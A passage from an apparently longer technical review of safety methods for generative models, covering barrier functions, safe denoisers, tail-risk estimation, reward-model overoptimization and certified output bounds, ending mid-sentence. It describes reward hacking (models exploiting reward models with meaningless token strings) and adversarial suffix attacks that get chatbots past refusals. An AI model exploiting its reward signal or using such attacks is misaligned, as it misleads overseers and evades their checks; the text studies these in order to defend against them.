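No finite guidance strength guarantees that an image will obey a rule. Projection enforces a rule by replacing each forbidden sample with the nearest allowed one. On the number line, it moves every value above 2 to 2 and every value below −2 to −2. The variance stays at 0.92, but 4.6 percent of samples now lie exactly at 2 or −2, where the filtered distribution puts none, so the KL divergence from the base model is infinite. Redrawing the forbidden samples avoids the infinite divergence.

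Projecting an unfinished image at every step can disrupt the picture further. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) required the lower third of generated bedroom images to be dark. With projection, the model drew a room with what looked like a strip of black tape across the bottom. Their method produced a coherent room with dark furniture. The comparison relies on example pictures, not a measurement over many images.

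The method comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep machines within safe limits. The developer must supply a function h that is zero or positive for every allowed output and negative for every forbidden one. On the number line, for example, h(x) = 4 − x² allows the values from −2 to 2. The function must have a continuous gradient, which must not be zero at the boundary of the allowed region. This region can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces. In one test, part of the image had to match either of two windows, and the starting noise determined which one appeared.

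Pure noise almost always breaks the rule, so the method begins with an allowance large enough to admit it and shrinks this allowance to zero by the last step. The margin is h plus the current allowance. Each step then works as follows:

1. The software draws the random noise for the step.
2. It estimates whether the next image's margin would fall below a fixed fraction of the current margin.
3. If so, it adds the smallest push along the gradient of h that prevents this.

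The safety proof starts with a margin that is zero or positive. Each new margin is at least a nonnegative fraction of the previous one, so the margin never becomes negative. At the end the allowance is zero, so h itself must be zero or positive for every draw of the noise.

Gadginmath and colleagues also bound the KL divergence of the controlled samples from the base model. The bound sums the squared size of each push divided by g², so a push of the same size adds less to it early on, when the image is mostly noise. Choosing the smallest push at each step keeps that step's contribution low, but it doesn't minimize the total or produce the filtered distribution. In a test on the paths of a chaotic physical system, the corrected path ended almost exactly at the edge of the allowed region, as a projected sample would.

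The proof applies if each push satisfies the margin condition exactly. The working software instead approximates h with a straight line over each step, which makes the push easy to calculate but introduces an error. Gadginmath and colleagues don't bound how far these errors could add up, so the proof doesn't cover the software. The evidence for the software comes from their experiments, in which they report no violations.

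They measured the effect on quality and diversity by requiring a particular 50 × 70 pixel window to appear in images of bedrooms. They masked the window and compared 500 controlled images with 500 uncontrolled ones, using four ways of shrinking the allowance.

| | Uncontrolled | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| FID from uncontrolled images | – | 47.1 to 47.2 |
| KID from uncontrolled images | – | 0.010 |
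| Vendi score | 7.35 | 6.62 to 6.66 |

The shift was small when measured by the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which serves the same purpose as FID but is less distorted by small samples. The apparently large FID is hard to interpret because FID is too high when samples are small and there was no comparison between two uncontrolled sets. Diversity fell by about 10 percent. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the shared window, since only some rooms suit it, and a perfect filter would also lose the others. They didn't compare the method with such a filter, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss was avoidable. Computation rose by about 13 percent.

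### Why "unsafe image" is hard to write as a region

A dark floor is easy to define because it is a rule about pixel values. A 256 × 256 image consists of 196,608 numbers, and no known formula uses them to separate violent pictures from harmless ones. Moving a figure a few pixels changes thousands of values without changing the meaning, and a small change to one object can turn a toy into a weapon. Some distinctions, such as the one between a medical photograph and a sexual one, also depend on context outside the image.

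A developer could use a classifier's score as h. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this with neural-network classifiers and with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. The method failed several times because the classifier gave unsafe images high safety scores, so the method applied no push. The guarantee still held for the region the classifier scored as safe, but that region contained unsafe images.

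Steering by a classifier's gradient may make such errors more common. Ho and Salimans noted that classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an image until a classifier misclassifies it. A barrier method that follows the same gradient searches for the smallest change that gets the image classified as safe, and that change may not make the image safe.

Many image generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. In preliminary tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gadginmath and colleagues found that the barrier steered images toward the allowed region but no longer enforced the limit exactly, because the decoder introduces its own errors.

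Safe denoisers take examples of unwanted images instead of a formula. Mingyu Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how it steers generation away from a set of unsafe, copyrighted or private images without retraining the model. A denoiser estimates the finished image from a noisy one by averaging all the images that could have produced it. If D is this average over all images, D_unsafe the average over unsafe ones only, and V the probability that the noisy image came from a safe one, then

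D_safe = D + β × (D − D_unsafe), with β = (1 − V)/V.

This follows from D = V × D_safe + (1 − V) × D_unsafe, where V is the same value function as in text generation. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* states that using the exact values of these quantities provably produces samples from the safe denoiser. So although the method looks like soft guidance, its target is the filtered distribution.

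Negative guidance has the same form but replaces β with a fixed strength s. The correct weight is 0.01 when V is 0.99, 1 when V is 0.5 and 9 when V is 0.1, so a constant strength of 1 is 99 times too strong for a noisy image that is almost certainly safe and nine times too weak for one that is probably unsafe. Newer methods let the correction depend on the unfinished image. For example, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that existing training-free methods link the parts of the safety control too tightly, and makes the intervention an explicit function of the current state.

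The exact result assumes that the training data divide cleanly into safe and unsafe images. It also requires D_unsafe and β, which the pretrained model doesn't supply, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out. With a finite set of examples, D_unsafe is a weighted average of those examples, and the weights fall sharply with distance from the noisy image. Late in generation, when little noise remains, only images very close to an example receive a noticeable correction. This suits a developer who wants to stop a model from reproducing particular copyrighted pictures, but it offers much less protection against a violent scene that looks like none of the examples.

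A developer who has only a classifier can still use it to filter finished images. Filtering doesn't follow the classifier's gradient, so it doesn't steer images toward the classifier's mistakes.

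## Rare but severe outputs

Most comparisons so far have counted unwanted outputs without measuring how much harm each one does. Counts are misleading when the rarest outputs are also the worst, because one piece of fatal advice can do more harm than thousands of rude replies.

### Expected harm

A model's expected harm is the sum over all outputs of probability times severity. Suppose the pharmacy bot's base model is rude in one reply in 100, gives a wrong dose in one in 10,000 and gives potentially fatal advice in one in a million. Let the severities be 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The table shows the expected harm per million replies, with λ = 1 for both tilts.

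| Reply | Base model | Tilt, energy follows severity | Tilt, energy stops at 5 | Filter misses 1% of each kind | Filter misses half of fatal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 10,000 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong dose | 100,000 | 37 | 680 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fatal advice | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 6,800 | 10,100 | 505,000 |
| Total | 1,110,000 | 3,740 | 11,200 | 11,200 | 506,000 |

Fatal advice is the base model's rarest failure, but it causes 90 percent of the expected harm. The first tilt nearly eliminates that harm because its energies (1, 7.9 and 14.8) rise with the logarithm of severity. Under a tilt, an output that is a thousand times as severe needs at least 6.9/λ more energy to offset the added severity.

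The second tilt uses a score that saturates, or stops rising, at 5. By the odds formula, this tilt lowers the odds of any output against a harmless one by a factor of at most e^(5λ), however large the harm. At λ = 1, this factor is 148 for both a wrong dose and fatal advice. Raising λ to 3 would increase it to about 3.3 million, but would also tilt more strongly against replies that are merely wordy or vague.

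Many scores are bounded. A yes/no score has only two values, and a classifier's probability cannot exceed one. Developers also cap scores to make training more stable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits, which would have no incentive to take huge losses into account.

A filter removes outputs regardless of severity. The harm that remains from each kind of output is proportional to the filter's miss rate for that kind, so a filter that misses 1 percent of every kind cuts the expected harm by 99 percent. In the last column, the checker misses half of the fatal advice, perhaps because the advice uses technical language. Its overall miss rate rises only from 1 percent to 1.005 percent, because fatal advice is a small share of unwanted outputs, but the expected harm rises 45-fold. A developer therefore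 needs to measure the miss rate separately for each severe kind of output, and can set a stricter threshold for those kinds if more false alarms are acceptable.

### Why training seldom removes rare failures

Reinforcement learning directly lowers an output's probability only when the model samples that output. Otherwise, the probability falls only if other outputs become more likely or the model generalizes from similar bad outputs. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs and each training step samples 500, the failure appears about once every 2,000 steps.

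Progress also slows as bad outputs become rarer. In a model that can produce only one good and one bad output, trained without a KL penalty, the average step lowers the log odds of the bad output in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. When p is small, 1/p therefore grows by about the same amount at each step. Reducing p from one in 100 to one in 1,000 adds 900 to 1/p, and reducing it to one in 10,000 adds another 9,000, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the one before.

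Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that some systems will process far more inputs in deployment than in training. Training alone therefore cannot reliably make a behavior rare enough if it must not occur even once in deployment.

### Training a second model to find bad outputs

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe that looks for bad outputs instead of waiting for them. It trains the main model alongside a second one, the proposal, which learns to write low-reward replies. Each step works as follows:

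1. The proposal writes several replies to a prompt.
2. The software weights these replies to approximate samples from a reversed tilt, proportional to π(y) × exp(−b × r(y)), where π is the main model's current distribution and b is the strength of the tilt toward low reward.
3. The software updates the proposal to match this target more closely.
4. The main model writes its own replies, which the software uses for an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
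5. The same update also lowers the main model's log probability of the weighted replies from the proposal.

The target changes as the main model improves, so the proposal keeps shifting toward bad outputs that are still relatively likely. Zhao and colleagues train the proposal on forward KL to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible.

They also tried a hard version of the target, containing only outputs below a reward threshold, but it generally performed worse. They suspect this is because the tilt always pushes the proposal toward the lowest rewards, while the threshold gives no signal when none of the sampled replies falls below it.

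In their first test, a small language model called DistilGPT2 continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could measure the result almost exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the bad outputs instead of sampling them.

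Standard reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs rarer, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing their probability and ended with a much lower one, at nearly the same average reward. However, average reward doesn't measure variety, and without a KL penalty the trained model wrote phrases such as "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong KL penalty, it wrote more natural continuations, such as "college professor". RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than ordinary training with extra punishment for low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

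The next two tests used instruction-following models and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum reply length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Definition of a bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.2 (λ = 5) | 2 (λ = 0.5) |
| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

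In both settings, RePULSe improved the trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs, although in the smaller setting only where that rate was already low. The method samples from two models, which takes about twice the computation, so the researchers gave it half as many updates of the main model in the comparison. Attacks that add an optimized string of tokens to the prompt also appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the researchers tried them on only ten prompts.

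These tests provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures, because 10,000 or 50,000 replies are too few to measure them. The same reward model also supplied the training signal and identified the bad outputs. If it scored a dangerous reply too highly, training would not remove the reply and the test would not flag it.

### What suppressing bad outputs costs

With a KL penalty, the tilted distribution has the highest average return, but it gives bad outputs some probability whenever the base model does. Zhao and colleagues note that once training reaches this distribution, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the average return.

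The formula for J implies that removing a bad share ε of the tilted distribution lowers the return by at least −log(1 − ε)/λ. Conditioning on the remaining outputs achieves this minimum. With ε = 0.3 percent and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.006, on a reward scale that runs from about −10 to 10. A much larger loss comes from the training method or the network, for example when lowering the probability of a bad reply also lowers the probability of good replies that resemble it. Zhao and colleagues found that average return fell too much when they gave the suppression term a large weight.

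RePULSe's results also depend on training the main model nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. The researchers expect RePULSe's advantage to return with enough computation, but did not test this.

Scale may be a greater difficulty. The proposal has little to learn from when the main model rarely produces bad outputs, as when a developer is trying to remove the last failures from a well-trained chatbot. The proposal must also keep finding new kinds of failure as the main model changes, which may be harder with longer replies. Because the proposal is trained to write harmful text, a capable one would itself be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

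### Optimizing the worst outcomes

Another approach is to change the training objective to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. Rare bad outcomes then count for more, because making good replies better does not raise CVaR.

Optimizing the worst outputs is difficult because plain sampling rarely produces them. A developer who optimizes the worst 1 percent discards 99 of every 100 outputs, and one who optimizes the worst 0.01 percent discards 9,999 of every 10,000. Zhao and colleagues report that most work on CVaR has dealt with small decision problems. One earlier method discarded fewer samples by learning where to sample, but it required either an exact solution or a setting that researchers could adjust to produce bad outcomes directly, and neither is available for a language model.

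A batch may also contain none of the outcomes that matter most. In the pharmacy example, the worst 1 percent of replies has an average severity of 111, of which fatal advice contributes 100. But only about one in 100 batches of 10,000 replies contains any fatal advice. In the others, the worst 1 percent has an average severity of about 11. CVaR also depends on the score, so if the energy is capped at 5, fatal advice counts no more than a wrong dose.

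### When a bad output scores well

A scorer can also overrate a bad output, and optimization then makes that output more likely. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty limits the damage from the error. Whether it does depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

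For any heavy-tailed reward, they prove that a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The proof raises the total probability of all outputs with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add about c or more to the average reward, and the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(reward above t) ).

Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new model raises that probability to 10/t. With t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1 percent. The average reward rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same rise in average reward requires a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the base model's reward exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats.

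If the high rewards come from errors, the model's outputs may be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of usefulness.

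Their measurements suggest that the problem was not severe in two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, although one test of Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Making a model output the best of that text 1 percent of the time would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

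Catastrophic Goodhart comes from extremely high rewards, so a developer can prevent it by capping the reward only at the top. Capping the bottom too would cause saturation, because severely harmful outputs need extremely low rewards to reflect their severity. An erroneously low reward would suppress a harmless output, which usually does far less damage than promoting a dangerous one.

### Limiting how much any output can rise

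A filter can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/A₁, where A₁ is the acceptance rate. If 99.9 percent of drafts pass, a dangerous reply that the checker mistakes for a good one becomes about 0.1 percent more common. A KL penalty sets no comparable limit. In the example above, outputs that were one in a billion became ten million times more common.

The difference comes from how each divergence treats large changes in probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio q(y)/a(y), so a huge ratio costs little if the new probability is still small. The Rényi divergence of order α,

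D_α(q‖a) = 1/(α − 1) × log( Σ q(y)^α × a(y)^(1−α) ),

penalizes large ratios more strongly as α rises. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without bound. For the filtered distribution, every order gives −log A₁, because all allowed outputs have the same ratio.

Suppose a developer allows a divergence of 1 nat, and the scorer badly overrates an output that the base model produces once in a billion times. Under a KL limit, the output's probability can rise to about 6 percent. Under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2, it can rise to about 4 in 100,000. A filter with the same divergence accepts 37 percent of drafts, so it can raise the output's probability to at most 2.7 in a billion.

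*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the rise in average reward finite. The theorem covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This includes many heavy-tailed distributions but not the 1/t³ tail above. The theorem limits how far the measured reward can rise, but it doesn't show that the outputs become more useful or less harmful.

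The best distribution under a Rényi limit combines exclusion with tilting. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, this distribution gives zero probability to every output whose reward r(y) is at or below some threshold t. It multiplies the probability of every other output by (r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)), where α is the Rényi order, and rescales. At α = 2, this factor increases linearly with the reward. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and all outputs above the threshold get nearly the same factor, so the result approaches a filter.

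Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on rewards made heavy-tailed, for instance by raising them to the eighth power while keeping their sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. With a KL penalty, the scores rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and generally leveled off. The pattern was similar when a model learned to exploit a real reward model with meaningless strings of tokens.

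All these runs used the same penalty weight. The Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so at the same weight it restrains the model more. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

A filter's limit offers little protection when the filter accepts very few outputs. Kwa and colleagues consider a filter that keeps only outputs with rewards above a threshold, and raise that threshold indefinitely. If the reward's error is independent of usefulness and has a much heavier tail, the average usefulness of accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average, because outputs pass almost entirely due to their errors. This problem may affect filters that keep only a few exceptional outputs, but not filters that remove only a few bad ones.

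### Estimating rates too small to observe

A model can produce no failures in n test outputs and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, 10,000 clean outputs show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean outputs.

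Importance sampling needs fewer outputs than plain sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful output. The developer samples from a proposal that produces harmful outputs more often than the model being tested, then corrects for the difference by counting each harmful output y as a(y)/q(y), where a(y) is its probability under the model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Harmless outputs count as zero, and the average is the estimate. If a harmful reply has probability 0.0001 under the model and 0.2 under the proposal, each occurrence counts as 0.0005. A sample of 500 from the proposal would contain about 100 occurrences, while a plain sample of the same size would probably contain none.

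Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random inputs, using transformers with one to four layers. The tokens had true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these rates from about 4.3 billion samples but gave each method only 65,536 model runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate. Extrapolating from the models' internal values was less accurate but doesn't require finding any example of the rare output.

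Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful replies from larger models. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions, without trying to trick the models into answering. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one reply that an automatic judge rated harmful.

| Model | One reply, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled replies |
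|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some questions, a harmful reply appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Small tests can also rank models wrongly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer questions than Qwen in small samples, but to more questions after 1,000 samples per question.

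The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of questions, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes it more likely to answer harmful questions. They keep the proposal close to the original model by mixing the two models' token probabilities and switching back to the original after a certain number of tokens. The ideal proposal would be the original model conditioned on a harmful output, the reverse of a safety filter, but sampling from it is generally intractable.

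The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so the comparison doesn't test much smaller estimates, such as their 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. They tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and it requires access to the model's weights.

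Small changes in a question's wording can change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by more than the sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 questions 25 times, without trying to make the questions more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million. For the most harmful rewrite, it was 28 percent. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low when the next user words the question differently.

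### Forecasting the worst query

Developers can test only a small fraction of the queries that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior, and convert it to the score −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

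Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the line continues, −log p falls by the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

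Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

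Forecast errors can be very large. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72 percent of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling replies. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50 percent.

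Risk can also add up across many queries, even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Attackers adapt to the model, and users find new uses for it, so the worst query in practice may be of a kind the test did not include.

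A separate filter makes rare failures easier to measure, because the developer can estimate two larger rates and multiply them. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, one draft in 10,000 was unwanted and the checker missed 1 percent of those, leaving about one unwanted output in a million. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 dangerous outputs with no misses, instead of 3 million clean outputs from the whole system. Those 300 must represent what the base model would write, including the wordings that are hardest for the checker to detect.

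## What each method can guarantee

Unlike these test results, a proof can cover cases nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved four kinds of guarantee for generative models: no output breaks a rule that software can check, risk stays below a limit for every prompt (even a hostile one), average risk stays below a limit, and the output distribution stays close to a reference model's.

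### Certainty about a rule software can check

A rejection filter never delivers an output that fails its check, and an exact grammar mask never completes an invalid text. Both guarantees hold for every prompt because the software always checks the output. For example, no attack can make a correctly masked model complete a malformed JSON document. Barrier functions can keep images inside a defined region if each correction is exact.

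All three guarantees are useful only if the rule captures what the developer cares about. For example, a valid JSON document can still specify a fatal dose. The guarantees also don't ensure that the user gets an answer. If nearly every draft for a prompt fails, the filter keeps redrawing or refuses, and a masked model may never finish.

Without a filter or mask, a developer can still try to bound how often the model breaks the rule on a particular prompt. Calculating this rate exactly would require checking every possible output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are very rare, sampling typically proves only that their probability is at least zero.

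The software in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance that a model's reply is acceptable. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text, computes the probabilities of its next tokens and checks any reply that is complete. The total probability of the replies that pass is the lower bound, and adding the probability of everything still unfinished gives the upper bound.

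The tests covered five models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task and system prompts written to provoke violations. On the toxicity task, Llama-3.3-70B provably breaks the rule more than 10 percent of the time on 279 prompts and at most 10 percent of the time on one. The other 20 remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes, with replies of at most 32 tokens.

The method is better at proving that a model is risky than that its failures are very rare. For Qwen3-4B on the same task, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply averaged 68 and 91 percent, so more than a fifth of the probability was unresolved. Proving a failure rate of at most one in a million would require resolving almost all of it, and the search grows quickly with reply length. The bounds also apply only to the prompts, checker and sampling settings used.

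### A bound for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that limits how likely a chatbot is to give any particular off-topic reply, whatever the prompt. The aim was a guarantee that would hold under any attack, such as when a user gets a health chatbot to help with tax fraud by adding a string of strange symbols to a request it had refused.

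VALID uses two models. The general model L reads the user's prompt x and writes the replies. The guide G is a much smaller model trained from scratch on text about the permitted subject. It never sees the prompt and only assigns a probability G(y) to each finished reply y. For a reply of N tokens, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a reply y from L.
2. Deliver it if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a threshold the developer sets.
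3. Otherwise discard it and try again, up to T times in total.
4. If every draft fails, decline to answer.

Let M be the complete system. Emde and colleagues prove that

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x.

The system delivers y only if it passes the test for this prompt, which requires L's chance of writing y on any one try to be at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T tries, so the chance that the system delivers y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). No choice of prompt x can raise this bound, because x doesn't appear in it.

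Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a reply about tax fraud has 20 tokens. A guide trained only on health texts might give each token a probability of about one in 1,000, or 2^(−10). The bound on the reply's probability is then 2^(100) × 2^(−200) = 2^(−100), or about 8 in 10^31. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token health reply a probability of one in eight, the bound is 2^(40). Probabilities never exceed one, so this bound doesn't limit the health reply.

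If an attack makes L very likely to write the tax reply, the ratio of L's probability to G's becomes too high and the reply fails the test. To get the reply through, the attacker must find a prompt that makes L unlikely to write it. The attacker can still repeat the request, and a thousand attempts can raise the total chance of success up to a thousandfold.

The threshold grows with the reply's length because the ratio does. If L gives every token of a good reply twice the probability that the guide gives it, the ratio is about 1,000 after ten tokens and 10^30 after a hundred. A fixed limit would therefore reject most long replies, including good ones.

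### Tests on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted subject | General model | Size of guide (parameters) | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other texts |
| Computer-science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | Other newsgroup topics, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

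When k was set so that the filter rejected 10 percent of on-topic texts, 95 percent of the off-topic texts in each of the three tests had a bound below 10^(−10). For the median off-topic answer in the medical test, the bound was about 10^24 times lower than the probability Llama gave that answer after an ordinary prompt.

The bounds were less consistent when Llama wrote the off-topic answers itself. The median bound was even tighter, about 10^33 times lower than Llama's own probability. But for a tenth of the answers, the bound was at least 100 million times higher than that probability, so the theorem did not prove any improvement for those prompts.

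If a developer requires every text in an off-topic test set to meet the same limit, the filter may also reject on-topic answers. In the medical test, it rejected 15 percent of them at a limit of 10^(−5). On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4 percent without a filter to 66.7 percent at that limit and 47.7 percent at 10^(−10). A question counted as correct if Llama chose the right option and the filter accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The drop in score therefore shows how often the filter rejected the written answer to a question Llama got right. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers the system would write.

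Allowing more tries reduces unnecessary refusals with little effect on the bound. Allowing five tries roughly halved the rejection rate for on-topic questions at thresholds above 2 and raised the bound only fivefold.

VALID restricts the subject of a reply but doesn't ensure that the reply is safe. Emde and colleagues expect the guide to distinguish poorly between similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take two pills today" is on-topic for a pharmacy, so the bound would probably allow it. The guide also doesn't check whether a reply fits the question. A tax chatbot's guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing taxes, where it is a good answer, or about taking showers, where it is a bad one.

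### Why small bounds can add up to no bound

VALID bounds the probability of each reply separately, but the same forbidden information can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If 10^12 replies each have a bound of 10^(−10), the bounds add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The true total may still be tiny, since the filter rejected 99 percent of off-topic texts at one medical setting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

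For forbidden replies of N tokens, the bounds sum to 2^(kN) × T times the guide's total probability of writing any of them. With k = 5 and N = 20, the first factor is about 10^30. For this total to be a useful bound, the guide would have to give these replies a combined probability below 10^-30, and a small neural network is very unlikely to be that reliable.

The difference between limiting the probability of each forbidden reply and limiting their combined probability matters even for a short list. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one reply from such a list per year. They suggest a limit of about 10^(−9) per request for each reply. At 315 million requests a year, any one listed reply would appear at most about once every three years on average, but a list of 1,000 replies could still produce up to 315 a year.

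A fixed limit on the ratio would avoid this problem. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which inspired VALID, compares a model with one that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. If no single output is more than c times as likely as under that safe model, no set of outputs is either, because a set's probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities. VALID loses this property because it lets the limit grow with length to avoid rejecting long on-topic replies.

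In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) bound the total probability of unsafe outputs by comparing several models. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates its probability under each model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it declines to answer.

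For every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, the risk after R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The developer doesn't need to know which models those are or define "unsafe". If two of three models each produce unsafe outputs once in a million times, ten rounds with s = 2 keep the risk to at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious.

The algorithm will not answer often unless the safe models tend to give the same outputs, and the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. Kalai and colleagues warn that some attacks work on many models at once, in which case even the safest models are not safe on the attack's prompt. In a small test with hidden messages in images, the algorithm returned none of the altered images in 30 trials, which are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 10 percent.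 It declined to answer 37 percent of the time with one round and never with four.

### A limit on average risk

A developer may have a cautious model with an acceptable failure rate and a newer one that is more useful but untested. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, developed a way to use as much of the new model as a chosen risk limit allows. They call each model's distribution over outputs a policy. With π₀ for the safe policy and π for the optimized one, the combined policy gives each output a probability proportional to

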